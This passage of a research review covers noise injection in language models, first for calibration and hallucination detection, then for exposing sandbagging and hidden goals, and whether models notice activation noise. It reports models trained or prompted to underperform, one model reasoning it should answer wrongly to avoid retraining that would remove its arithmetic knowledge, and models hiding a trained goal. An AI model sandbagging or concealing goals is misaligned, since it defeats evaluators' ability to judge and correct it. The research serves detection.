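| Mistral-7B | 78.1% → 81.3% | 73.0% → 75.0% | 77.6% → 79.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 71.6% → 76.1% | 70.6% → 71.6% | 74.0% → 75.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.2% → 79.3% | 67.6% → 69.1% | 73.4% → 75.1% |

The score never fell, and it rose by an average of 4.4 points on maths, 1.8 on commonsense and 1.1 on trivia. Two of the fifteen gains, Phi-3-mini's on trivia and Llama-2-13B's on commonsense, are within the reported margins of error. Maths may benefit most because a long solution has more points where the model's top choices are nearly tied and noise can change which one it picks, while a trivia answer is only a few words. Accuracy also rose slightly with noise.

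Liu and colleagues describe the method as a "training-free Bayesian ensemble", in which averaging over the draws combines the uncertainty between the noisy models with the ordinary uncertainty of sampling. Each draw produces a single answer, so the entropy they threshold includes both. A question with two equally good answers would therefore look as suspicious as one on which the noisy models disagree. This matters little on tests where every question has one right answer.

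The comparison is fair in that both methods get ten answers. But the models are small and now old, and a gain of four AUROC points is modest. It means that out of 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the better method ranks about four more correctly.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

Averaging the probabilities from several noisy runs usually gives lower confidence than a single clean run, partly because different noisy runs can favour different answers. In the earlier example, each noisy run gives its top answer 90%, but the average gives each answer 50%. The top answer's probability in the average can never exceed the average of the noisy runs' top probabilities.

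Confidence falls even when every draw favours the same answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, the top one leads by a margin of m, and the noise adds a Gaussian number with standard deviation v to that margin. Pushing a 90% answer up by one unit of margin raises it to 96%, but pushing it down by one unit lowers it to 77%, so the losses outweigh the gains. The average is approximately

σ(m / √(1 + πv²/8)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

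This is the same as dividing the margin by a temperature of √(1 + πv²/8).

| Clean confidence | v = 0.2 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.8% | 87% | 80% |
| 70% | 69.9% | 67% | 63% |

Averaging over noise improves calibration when a model is overconfident and worsens it when the model is underconfident. If a model gives 90% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, averaging over noise with v = 2 removes the error. If it gives those answers 70%, the same noise widens the gap from 10 points to 17. Noise small enough to leave most answers unchanged (v = 0.2) has almost no effect in either case.

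There are exceptions. An answer with less than half the probability tends to gain probability from averaging. Noise can also raise confidence if it shifts the average margin, and uniform noise between 0 and a maximum may do this because its mean isn't zero.

If v in the formula were the same for every question, noise would shrink all the confidences by the same rule and leave their order unchanged. A temperature fitted on questions with known answers would have the same effect in one run, and it could also raise the confidence of an underconfident model. Noise improves AUROC only to the extent that wrong answers are more sensitive to it than right ones with the same margin. The gains that Liu and colleagues measured suggest that wrong answers are at least a little more sensitive.

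### Pushing the last activation towards a different word

An experimenter can also measure an answer's stability by pushing the activation in the direction that most threatens it. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, do this with a method called CCPS. For each token t of an answer, they take the final activation h and compute the gradient of −log p(t). This gives the direction in which the token's probability falls fastest. With d as that direction scaled to length 1, they compute the output probabilities at

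h + ε·d, for ε = 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20

They then summarize the results, including the distance needed to change the top word and the margin that remained after each push. A small neural network, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, uses these summaries to estimate the chance that the whole answer is right.

The next table shows the results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. LitCab trains one layer that adjusts the model's logits, and Calibration Tuning fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers.

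| Model | Measure | LitCab | Calibration Tuning | CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ECE | 10.9% | 10.7% | 6.5% |
| | AUROC | 77.1% | 62.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ECE | 45.6% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| | AUROC | 65.3% | 64.8% | 81.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | ECE | 13.5% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| | AUROC | 78.2% | 56.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ECE | 43.2% | 45.2% | 6.3% |
| | AUROC | 67.2% | 51.6% | 82.8% |

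CCPS was the best or joint best on both measures for all four models. On harder multiple-choice questions, its ECE was even lower, between 4.2% and 4.6%. Its lead was smaller on open-ended answers, which Calibration Tuning ranked better for Llama (70.9% against 69.3%) and Qwen2.5-14B (69.3% against 66.6%).

Some of LitCab's scores look wrong, though, so the largest improvements over it need checking. Under the usual definitions, a Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE. An ECE of 45.6% therefore requires a Brier score of at least 20.8%, but the paper reports 20.0%. For Qwen2.5-32B, the minimum is 18.7% and the reported score is 15.9%.

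CCPS is also weaker evidence for the idea behind noise than it first appears, because the push happens after the last layer, where only the multiplication by the unembedding matrix follows. The gradient is a combination of that matrix's rows, weighted by the output probabilities. The method therefore tests how firmly the output layer favours a word, not whether the reasoning that led there would survive a disturbance. The entropy of the unperturbed output was among the classifier's most useful inputs, so part of the signal was available without a push, but the distance needed to change the word and the remaining margin also helped.

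Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, argue the opposite, that truthful answers are less stable than hallucinated ones. They append a "noise prompt", a sentence with learned adjustments to its embeddings, to a question and answer, and measure how far the activations in a middle layer move. They think the activations move more for truthful answers because those answers depend on evidence in the input that the noise can obscure, while hallucinated answers have little such support. The method raised AUROC on a test of common misconceptions by 4.78 points over earlier methods. However, its training rewards large movements for truthful answers and small ones for hallucinated answers, so the result shows that a trained system can separate the two this way but is little evidence of which moves more under untrained noise. It does show that stability isn't a safe sign of truth for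 every perturbation and every measurement.

### Training a model to give stable answers

Noise-augmented fine-tuning tries to prevent hallucinations instead of detecting them. Khadangi and colleagues train a model with noise in a few selected layers, and minimize

0.5 · L(clean) + 0.5 · L(soft) + 0.1 · L(consistency)

L(clean) is the ordinary loss on the right answer, computed without noise. L(soft) is the KL divergence between the clean model's probabilities, flattened by a temperature, and the noisy model's. L(consistency) is the KL divergence between the predictions of two runs with different noise. The last two terms penalize the model whenever noise changes its predictions.

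The training set was small and deliberately easy, with 832 synthetic questions and answers on subjects such as history and geography. The paper reports fewer hallucinations afterwards. On standard benchmarks, its best noisy settings beat fine-tuning without noise by small amounts:

| Model and benchmark | Without noise | Best reported with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B, graduate-level science | 25.4% | 27.8% |
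| Qwen-0.5B, graduate-level science | 26.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen-0.5B, MMLU-Pro | 17.4% | 18.8% |
| Mistral-7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 44.3% | 45.8% |

The science questions have four options, so these scores are close to what guessing would give. Each figure in the last column is the best of several combinations of layers and noise levels, while the baseline had only one setting. Picking the best result could easily produce a difference of one or two points. The baseline also used only the ordinary loss, so even a real gain might come from the added loss terms rather than the noise.

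These benchmarks measure accuracy, not calibration, and the consistency term could make calibration worse. It rewards a model for giving the same prediction under noise whether or not the prediction is right. A model that learned to do this well would repeat its mistakes as consistently as its correct answers, so the noise test for uncertainty would no longer work on it.

### Answers that are stable and wrong

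Ordinary training can produce the same problem. If a model has thoroughly learned a popular misconception, or consistently misreads a question in the same way, every noisy run gives the same wrong answer.

In an unusually clear example, Jerge and Evans feed a model's final activation back in as its next input for up to eight steps before it answers. At the start, they add Gaussian noise 20% as long as the activation. The table shows how often the most common answer from five runs was right at each level of agreement. The last row is the AUROC calculated from their counts.

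| Runs that agree | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | gpt-oss-20B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 91% | 87% | 39% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 64% | 37% |
| 3 of 5 | 62% | 52% | 36% |
| 2 of 5, others all different | 43% | 17% | 33% |
| AUROC | 77% | 74% | 52% |

Agreement between runs is a good guide to correctness for Qwen on both tests, but it is nearly useless for gpt-oss-20B on MMLU. All five runs of that model agreed on 430 questions, and 262 of those answers were wrong. The model needed a modified version of the method, which may have damaged its answers, but a user could not have known from the agreement that they were unreliable. On MMLU, three of the five models had error rates above 15% on their unanimous answers, contrary to the claim in the paper's summary that unanimity brings error rates below 15%.

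Stable errors also occur without noise. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of hallucinations about facts the models could demonstrably recall came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some of these confident errors recur across different settings and that existing remedies help little. If rewording the question doesn't remove an error, small activation noise probably won't either.

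This limits how well any stability test can do. If a fraction f of the wrong answers look exactly like right ones, the highest possible AUROC is 1 − f/2, which is about 95% for f = 9% and about 78% for f = 43%. Right answers can be unstable too, and *HACK* found many with low certainty. A noise test can therefore help find guesses, but agreement between runs is not independent evidence that an answer is right, because all the runs share the same training.

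### Cost compared with resampling and probes

Adding noise takes as many runs as plain resampling, which asks the same question several times at an ordinary temperature. It can take slightly more compute, because plain resampling processes the prompt only once for all the answers, while runs with different noise on the prompt can share only part of the cache.

| Method | Runs per question | Access needed | Labelled answers |
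|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | Output probabilities | None |
| Probe on activations | 1 | Activations | For training |
| CCPS | 1, plus a gradient and five output calculations per token | Activations and unembedding matrix | For training |
| Plain resampling | K | Text only | None |
| Activation noise | K | Activations | Some, to set the amount |
| Monte Carlo dropout | K (30 or 100 in the studies above) | Activations, ideally of a model trained with dropout | None |

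Plain resampling is a strong alternative to adding noise. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on models from three families, using trivia, maths and programming questions. The two best methods overall resample answers and measure how similar the answers are. Both need only the text of the answers, so they also work with commercial models.

Jerge and Evans ran a control to separate the effect of noise from the effect of repetition. Qwen2.5-7B answered 71.0% of grade-school maths questions correctly with one run, 76.4% with five runs without noise, and 78.2% with five runs with noise. Repetition therefore accounted for three quarters of the gain. The remaining 1.8 points amount to about 16 questions and could be due to chance. Jerge and Evans don't report how well agreement between the noiseless runs separated right answers from wrong ones, which matters most for estimating uncertainty.

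Single-run methods avoid the repetition. One is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared probes with the average probability of the answer's tokens on 500 trivia questions. The token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 75.2% for the probabilities and 67.1% for the probe. Unlike the token probabilities, the probe can be used before the model has written anything, although its AUROC at that point was only 63.0%.

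*Unsure but Certain* got a better result from activations than Roy and colleagues did. On maths problems with noisy prompts, a trained linear classifier raised the ranking score of Llama 3 8B to 72.1%, from 62.8% using the model's ordinary confidence. The difference between the two studies may be due to how much of the answer they used. In *Unsure but Certain*, a classifier given only the prompt's activations reached 64.7%, and adding the answer's activations raised this to 72.0%. Roy and colleagues used only the first few tokens of the answer. *Trust in One Round* (2026) also uses the whole answer, and measures how smoothly the activations change from token to token in a single run.

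*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) estimates the disagreement term from a family of small draft models instead of repeated runs of the large one, on the grounds that resampling the large model is slow and often mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

Token probabilities from a single run of Qwen2.5-7B gave an AUROC of 75.2% on trivia, while ten noisy runs gave 79.4% for Mistral-7B and 75.1% for Llama-2-7B. The models and questions differ, so this isn't a proper comparison, but it shows that the nine extra runs might add little on short factual answers. Token probabilities are probably the right starting point when only one run is practical. With ten runs, it makes sense to start with plain resampling and add noise only if it improves the ranking on labelled questions of the same kind.

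## Using noise to look for hidden capabilities

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. It worries evaluators because they treat a low score on, for example, a test of weapons knowledge as reassuring. Researchers have used noise to look for sandbagging since 2024, on the hypothesis that noise disrupts the underperformance before it damages the underlying ability. If so, a sandbagging model's score should rise as the noise increases, then fall once the noise damages the ability too, while the score of a model that isn't sandbagging should only fall.

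Almost all the evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained or prompted to underperform. In some cases, the prompt told the model to answer wrongly. Other models were "password-locked", meaning fine-tuned to answer well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. Researchers can use the password to check that the model still has the ability.

### Why the underperformance might break first

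A model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly has to work out the right answer, retain the instruction and give a different answer. Noise can make a model worse at following instructions while its answers still look good, as the smoothing defence did to Vicuna. If the noise stops the model from following the instruction but not from working out the right answer, the model's score goes up.

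There is less reason to expect this when the underperformance comes from training. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) used prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters underperform. They calculated the difference between the average activations in honest and sandbagging runs, then set the activations' component along that direction to its honest value at a single layer. This recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96%. The edit had to come after the early layers had produced the sandbagging signal and before a later layer used it to choose an answer.

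Random noise has only a tiny component along any one direction, so it can't erase such a signal directly. To reveal a hidden capability, the noise would have to disturb the layers that write or read the signal more than it disturbs the layers that work out the answer.

Targeted damage to a model can restore a hidden ability. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, looked for the attention heads whose links to related heads weakened most when a model sandbagged. They then set those heads' outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt. This raised the MMLU accuracy of Qwen3-32B, which they had told to underperform, from 27% to 65%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 27%.

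### Noise in the weights

The main evidence for the hypothesis is in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. All of its noise is in the weights. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the model's score b without noise.
2. Draw Gaussian noise, add it to the parameters, and measure the score again. Do this for standard deviations σ from 0 to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001.
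3. Repeat the sweep until there are five, and take the highest score m from any of them.
4. Compute the improvement ratio, φ = m/b.

The sweep stops at σ = 0.01 because the models became incoherent beyond it. To compare this with activation noise, consider a matrix that multiplies an input with d entries. Weight noise changes each output by about σ√d times the RMS of the input. This is 0.077 times the RMS for d = 4,096 and σ = 0.0012, the best setting for Llama-3-8B on MMLU. If the matrix's own entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, the noise has an amplitude of 0.06 relative to the output at each multiplication. At σ = 0.01, the relative amplitude would be 0.5.

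The next table gives the range of ratios across benchmarks. The ordinary version of each model received the password, a prompt that asked for accurate answers or, for Mistral Large, an incentive to do well.

| Model | Ordinary | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 1.03–1.14 | 1.18–1.97 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 1.00–1.07 | 1.52–2.48 |
| Phi-3-mini, prompted | 1.00–1.05 | 1.27–1.76 |
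| Phi-3-small, prompted | 1.02–1.05 | 1.20–1.54 |
| Phi-3-medium, prompted | 1.03–1.05 | 2.25–10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 1.00–1.05 | 1.56–2.74 |
| Mistral-7B, password-locked | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, password-locked | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, given an incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The two columns don't overlap, although the gap between 1.14 and 1.18 is narrow. A sweep with one noise draw instead of five gave a ratio above the highest ordinary one 82% of the time. The figure was 96% on grade-school science questions but only 58% on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution. A simple classifier given only the ratio identified sandbagging with 96% accuracy in models it hadn't trained on.

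The locked models and Mistral Large received a low-rank form of noise that takes fewer computing resources. The paper's derivation implies that this noise is about eight times as strong per weight as the direct noise it is meant to match. The two forms gave similar results in one check on Llama-3-8B, but σ values may not be comparable across experiments.

Mistral Large is the most realistic case, because nobody told it to underperform. The researchers used the system prompt to ask for its best work on maths problems, then had it open a developer's note warning that a score above 5% would lead to training that removed its knowledge of arithmetic. Without noise, the model got 20 of 30 problems right and wrote in its reasoning that it should answer wrongly to stay under the threshold. Two noisy versions got all 30 right and never mentioned the note in their reasoning, so the noise may simply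 have made the model overlook it. The underperformance also disappeared when the researchers removed a phrase from the system prompt about the model's answers being monitored.

### Guessing can look like recovery

Random guessing on questions with four options scores about 25%. A model that obeys an instruction to answer wrongly can score well below that. If it scores 5%, noise that merely scrambles its answers will raise its score to about 25%, an improvement ratio of 5, even though the model has recovered no ability.

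Current models can score even lower. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked frontier models to answer multiple-choice questions at a set fraction of their ability. Claude Opus 5 scored 1.2% when asked for 20%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.2% when asked for 30%. Scrambling those answers would raise the scores to chance, a ratio of about 21. But an evaluator wouldn't need noise to catch this, because a model can only get nearly every question wrong if it recognizes the right answers and avoids them.

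A model told to underperform may favour one option position rather than avoid the right answer. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told Llama-3-8B to sandbag on 2,000 questions with ten options each. Its accuracy fell from 38% to 22%, still above the 10% expected from guessing. The model chose option E about half the time, even after Cacioli rotated the options so that E contained a different answer. With the options rotated, it was right on 72% of the questions whose answer was E and on 4% of those whose answer was A. Making this model's answers random would lower its score towards 10%, so guessing couldn't explain an increase.

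But a preference for one letter may be unusually easy for noise to remove. Gan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a weaker one, and it began to favour the letter D. Subtracting the average shift in the letters' logits raised its accuracy from 53% to 73%. A single sample of weight noise can also shift a letter's logit in the same direction on many questions, so among hundreds of noisy models a few may cancel the preference by luck. The recovered ability would be real, but an evaluator couldn't infer from it whether noise could bring out a hidden ability to write a long proof or a program.

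### The best of many scores

The improvement ratio uses the highest score from the whole search, so luck inflates it. Suppose noise has no real effect and a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. Its scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest of 100 independent scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 62.5%, which gives a ratio of 1.25. If the chance is 10% instead, the highest of 100 scores is about 18%, for a ratio of about 1.8. Five sweeps of 100 noise levels produce 500 scores, which would raise these ratios to about 1.3 and 2.0.

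Real scores under noise aren't independent. Weak noise changes few answers, and strong noise makes the model worse. The ordinary models' ratios on MMLU averaged only 1.04, which suggests that luck added a few points at most. However, the same gain produces a larger ratio when the starting score is low. A gain of 3 points gives a ratio of 1.05 for a model that starts at 65% and 1.3 for one that starts at 10%. Noise may also flip a sandbagging model's answers more easily, because the answer it would normally give competes with the one it has been told to give.

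The ordinary models went through the same search on the same questions, so they are a good control for luck at their own, higher scores. They don't show how the search affects a low score. Testing that would require a model that scores 10% because it can't do better. The significance tests and the classifier don't solve this problem, because both compare ratios that a lower starting score could inflate. The paper also reports that the best score kept rising as the number of noise draws increased to 100, but the best of a larger set of scores tends to be higher by chance alone.

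Another control tested whether the length of the prompt caused the improvement. The researchers told Llama-3-8B to get at most x% of the answers right, and changed only the number. At every setting below 70, noise improved performance by more than 10%. This rules out prompt length as the cause. It also counts against guessing as the cause, because scrambling the answers would lower the score of a model that was getting 50% or 60% right. But luck alone could produce a 10% improvement.

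### Which results hold up

Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 on science questions is probably one of the soundest results, although it looks the most suspicious. No score can exceed 100%, so the model must have started below 10%, far under the guessing rate. The paper's table gives only ratios, but if the test had 100 questions and the starting score was the same in all five repetitions, only a starting score of 7% fits the reported average. The score would then have risen to 72%, which is too high to be explained by guessing or luck.

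The result for Mistral Large is also unlikely to be due to chance. If each answer had a two-thirds chance of being right, a model would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 attempts, but two noisy versions did so in a search of at most a few hundred versions. However, the result comes from one model in one setting, with a single run on 30 questions.

Other results are harder to interpret. The prompts for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B asked them to get about three quarters of the multiple-choice questions wrong. A model that complied exactly would already score 25%, so scrambling its answers wouldn't help. However, the best of 500 independent scores on a 100-question test would still give a ratio of about 1.5 by chance. Mistral's ratios of 2.44 and 2.48 on two of the tests are well above that, but Llama's 1.18 and 1.45 are not. Guessing is unlikely to explain the locked DeepSeek model's result,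 because it had to work out numerical answers. But its ratio of 5.00 has a standard error of 1.67, which suggests that it started with very few right answers, and luck affects the ratio most when that number is small.

### A retest on separate questions

Niyigaba and colleagues used weight noise as a baseline for their own method, and their procedure removes most of the effect of luck. They chose the amount of noise using 400 questions that weren't in the test, and reported the average of five trials instead of the best one. They prompted all four models to underperform.

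| Model | MMLU | WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | ARC (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% → 33% | 25% → 33% | 17% → 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% → 56% | 30% → 49% | 18% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% → 46% | 49% → 42% | 48% → 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% → 41% | 15% → 25% | 7% → 30% |

Qwen's scores ended far above the guessing rate on all three tests, so noise can recover an ability that a prompt suppresses. But it doesn't do so reliably. Noise didn't improve GPT-OSS-20B's score on MMLU, and it lowered the model's score on WMDP. Llama's score on WMDP rose only to the guessing rate. On ARC, Llama's five trials averaged 30% with a standard deviation of 30 points, so some noise draws must have worked very well and others hardly at all.

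Simpler methods sometimes did better. Five worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen's MMLU score to 73%, compared with 56% for noise, but Llama scored only 20% with the examples, compared with 41% for noise. Fine-tuning with LoRA on four correct demonstrations matched noise on MMLU for Qwen and beat it by 14 to 34 points for the other three models. Unlike noise, fine-tuning needs correct answers to train on.

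Noise mostly failed to reveal hidden capabilities in password-locked models. Two locked Mistral models scored about 16% with noise, which is below the guessing rate, but over 50% with five worked examples. Two others had extra training that scrambled their internal representations whenever the password was missing, and they scored essentially zero with noise.

### Noise also helps models that aren't sandbagging

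The UK AI Security Institute found a similarly weak effect in models trained to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added low-rank weight noise to two versions of Llama-3.3-70B that underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on the tests where the models underperformed and 1.038 on those where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied by about 0.1 from test to test, so any single ratio would be weak evidence of underperformance. For models merely told to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2.

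Noise often raised the scores even when the prompt contained the password and the models had no reason to hold back. Across models and tests, the ratio correlated at 0.74 with how far the model's score had fallen below the original Llama's. The pattern was about the same with and without the password. Taylor and colleagues conclude that noise detects any gap between what a model can do and what it shows, whether or not the gap is deliberate. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can leave an unintended gap.

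Part of that correlation is built in, because a low score without noise both widens the gap and inflates the ratio. The gains in unlocked models are better evidence for the conclusion. Not every ordinary model gains, though. Gan and colleagues found that weight noise changed the accuracy of an ordinary Qwen3.5-4B by less than a point before accuracy collapsed. A rise under noise is a good reason to try harder to bring out a model's abilities, for example by fine-tuning, but it isn't evidence of intent.

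### Noise in the activations

Evidence on activation noise is scarcer and more mixed. Clymer and colleagues reported an early success in 2024 with 324 pairs of models, where one model in each pair had learned to misbehave and hide it. By adding noise to the activations, they identified that model in 98% of the pairs. Choosing between two models is easier than judging a single one, because the evaluator knows that one of the two is hiding something.

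Experiments from 2025 added a random vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B at layer 7 of 28, keeping each vector fixed while the model wrote 64 answers at temperature 1. In one test, a small square marked the right option in every worked example. The model then chose the option with the square on a new question, even though that option was wrong. When asked to explain its choice, it rarely mentioned the square, but it did so more often with noise. It never mentioned a square when the examples didn't contain one, so the noise wasn't just causing it to invent explanations.

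In another test, the prompt told the model to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who always makes mistakes. Noise made right answers much more common when the model had to answer immediately. The effect was only moderate when the model could reason step by step, partly because the reasoning tended to override the instruction even without noise.

The results were much worse for a password-locked DeepSeek-Math-7B on 32 competition problems. When the model always chose its most likely next word, noise gave no improvement. At temperature 1, the best of 100 random vectors gave a small improvement, which could be luck. If the model had a 5% chance of solving each problem and noise did nothing, we would still expect the best of 100 vectors to solve about five of the 32.

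When the prompt contained the password, the same kind of noise barely affected the model's accuracy until the noise became too strong. The ability therefore survived levels of noise that didn't break the lock, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

The experimenter also tried to make the rare successes more common through expert iteration, in which a model writes many solutions, trains on the correct ones and repeats. In each round, the model wrote 640 solutions with noise and trained on up to 64 of them. It then attempted 100 new problems without noise. Adding noise never really helped at any layer or strength the experimenter tried. To help, the noise had to make the locked model solve problems more often than ordinary sampling did, and it rarely did.

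A well-chosen vector can unlock this kind of model. Another researcher trained vectors to have a large effect on later layers, and one vector raised a locked DeepSeek-Math-7B's score from 3% to 23% on the same type of problem. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a single direction often accounts for the underperformance.

Weight noise had a ratio of 5.00 on a locked DeepSeek-Math-7B, but the problems were easier and the ratio used the best score from a long search. Testing weight noise and activation noise on the same locked model and the same problems would show whether weight noise is better at revealing hidden capabilities.

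### Asking a model about a hidden goal

Noise might also get a model to reveal a hidden goal. In one audit, researchers trained a model to pursue such a goal, then trained it not to reveal the goal. They questioned it about its odd behaviour while adding the same random vector to the middle-layer activations of every token. At the most effective noise strength they tried, about 0.7% of the answers revealed the goal, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise.

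That is roughly a fivefold increase, but the rate is still low. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer, an auditor would need about 430 answers with noise and about 2,000 without it. The auditor would also have to recognize that answer among hundreds of others, and noise also makes false or strange statements more common. A single correct solution to a maths problem is informative because it can be checked, whereas a confession only gives the auditor a lead to investigate.

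The extra training may have made this model unusually hard to question. It could have taught the model to avoid certain subjects almost automatically, and noise would disrupt that less than a decision the model had to reason its way to. Noise did work on Mistral Large, whose underperformance depended on reasoning written out in its answers. The audit also tried only one way of adding noise, so adding it at other layers or drawing new noise for each token might have worked better.

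## Whether models notice noise in their activations

Many open models can detect noise added to their activations, at least when asked about it. Evaluators who use noise to expose sandbagging, as in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, may be wrong to assume that the model doesn't treat the noise as a sign of being tested.

Fornasiere and colleagues ran the main experiments, on eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They applied Gaussian noise or dropout to the activations for one sentence of the prompt and asked a multiple-choice question. They then began the model's answer with "the answer is:" and recorded the most likely next token. Each score comes from at least 1,000 trials with 20 prompt formats.

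### Finding the noisy sentence

In the easiest task, the prompt contains two copies of the same sentence, labelled A and B, and the model has to choose the one whose activations were perturbed. Because the copies are identical, the wording can't reveal the answer. With enough noise, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. Most models still reached 90% when the sentence was only three tokens long, and they didn't need advance warning of the noise.

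A model might answer correctly only because noise makes it more likely to choose a sentence, whatever the question. To test this, the researchers took two different sentences, added noise to one, and asked a simple question, such as which was about animals. The noisy sentence was the right answer half the time, so a model that always chose it would score 50%. Within the noise ranges given earlier, every model scored at least 95%.

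When the second copy was the noisy one, most models gave its words a higher probability than they gave the same words without noise, so the noise didn't make the sentence look less probable to those models. Fornasiere and colleagues guess that the prompt leads the models to expect an altered copy. They also speculate that the models register how far the activations are from normal ones, but they didn't test this.

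### Reporting noise in a single sentence

The next task shows the model one sentence and asks whether anyone perturbed it. Without noise, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. Most models answered "yes" at least 95.9% of the time at the strongest usable Gaussian noise, and they did so at least 66% of the time at the strongest usable dropout. Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B did worse.

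Yes-or-no questions are a risky way to test whether a model notices noise, because a perturbation can push the model towards "yes" on any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) showed this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They added a concept vector, a steering vector for an idea such as "dust", and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. The strongest injection in the first layer raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on this question, and by 3.22 on the question of whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detection was just a general push towards "yes".

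Fornasiere and colleagues therefore asked unrelated questions about noisy sentences. When the right answer was "no", as when they asked whether an English sentence was in French, no model answered "yes" more than 17.1% of the time, and six of the eight did so at most 6.4% of the time. When the right answer was "yes", most models became only slightly less accurate at the strongest noise. On questions with no knowable answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads, how often each model answered "yes" mostly reflected its usual preference. A general push towards "yes" can't explain these results.

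Olmo3.1-32B located the noise well but rarely reported it. Published versions of the model from several stages of training help explain why. The base model, before any training as an assistant, could locate the noisy sentence but answered the yes-or-no question at chance. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered "yes" more often as the noise grew. Training on human preferences with a method called DPO then made "yes" rarer, and the drop was even larger for the coin question. The model had become more reluctant to say "yes" when unsure, without becoming less sensitive to the noise. A model's "no" is therefore weak evidence that it didn't detect the noise.

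### Telling dropout from Gaussian noise

Naming the type of perturbation was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate on both types as the perturbation grew stronger, but Qwen3-32B still answered "dropout" nearly every time. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the share of sentences it labelled correctly rose from 95.8% to 99.0% for dropout and from 4.4% to 14.5% for noise. Its average accuracy across the two types rose only from 50% to 57%.

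The results were better when the labels were "masking" and "jitter". Qwen3-32B had almost no prior preference between these labels, and with them it identified Gaussian noise correctly 86.7% of the time.

Dropout could favour one word over another for reasons unrelated to meaning. To check this, the researchers tried 50 other pairs of labels, such as "X"/"Y" and "vanilla"/"chocolate", and none produced the same pattern in either Qwen model. This is good evidence that the meaning of the labels matters. However, the sample prompt in the paper also briefly describes each option ("random neuron dropping"), so the models didn't have to rely on the names alone.

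Most models could also learn the difference from labelled examples in the prompt. With up to nine examples of each type, three models averaged more than 75% accuracy. Accuracy also rose when both perturbations were strong, so the models weren't just telling a strong perturbation from a weak one. According to the paper's conclusion, all but one model learned the difference, but in its results two models, Llama3.1-8B and Olmo3.1-32B, stayed near chance.

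In the last control, the examples labelled dropout as noise and noise as dropout. If the labels were arbitrary names for two unfamiliar signals, swapping them should make no difference. Both Qwen models learned less well from the swapped labels. Swapping "X" and "Y" had a much smaller effect on Qwen3-32B, and the direction of that effect depended on which perturbation was stronger.

### Why a probe would be less surprising

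Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a simple probe on a model's activations could easily tell dropout from Gaussian noise. Dropout sets some entries to exactly zero, which Gaussian noise almost never does, and the probe would be trained on labelled examples of both. The eight models, however, were not trained with either perturbation, according to their technical reports, so "dropout" appeared in their training only as a word in text. How the two Qwen models connect that word to a disturbance in their own activations is unexplained.

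Locating a perturbation is easier to explain. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a linear probe with the model's own answers at several points in the training of OLMo 3 32B. They gave the model nine sentences and, in the first layer, added the same fixed vector to the activation of every token in one of them. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation. Random guessing would pick the right sentence 11.1% of the time.

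| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

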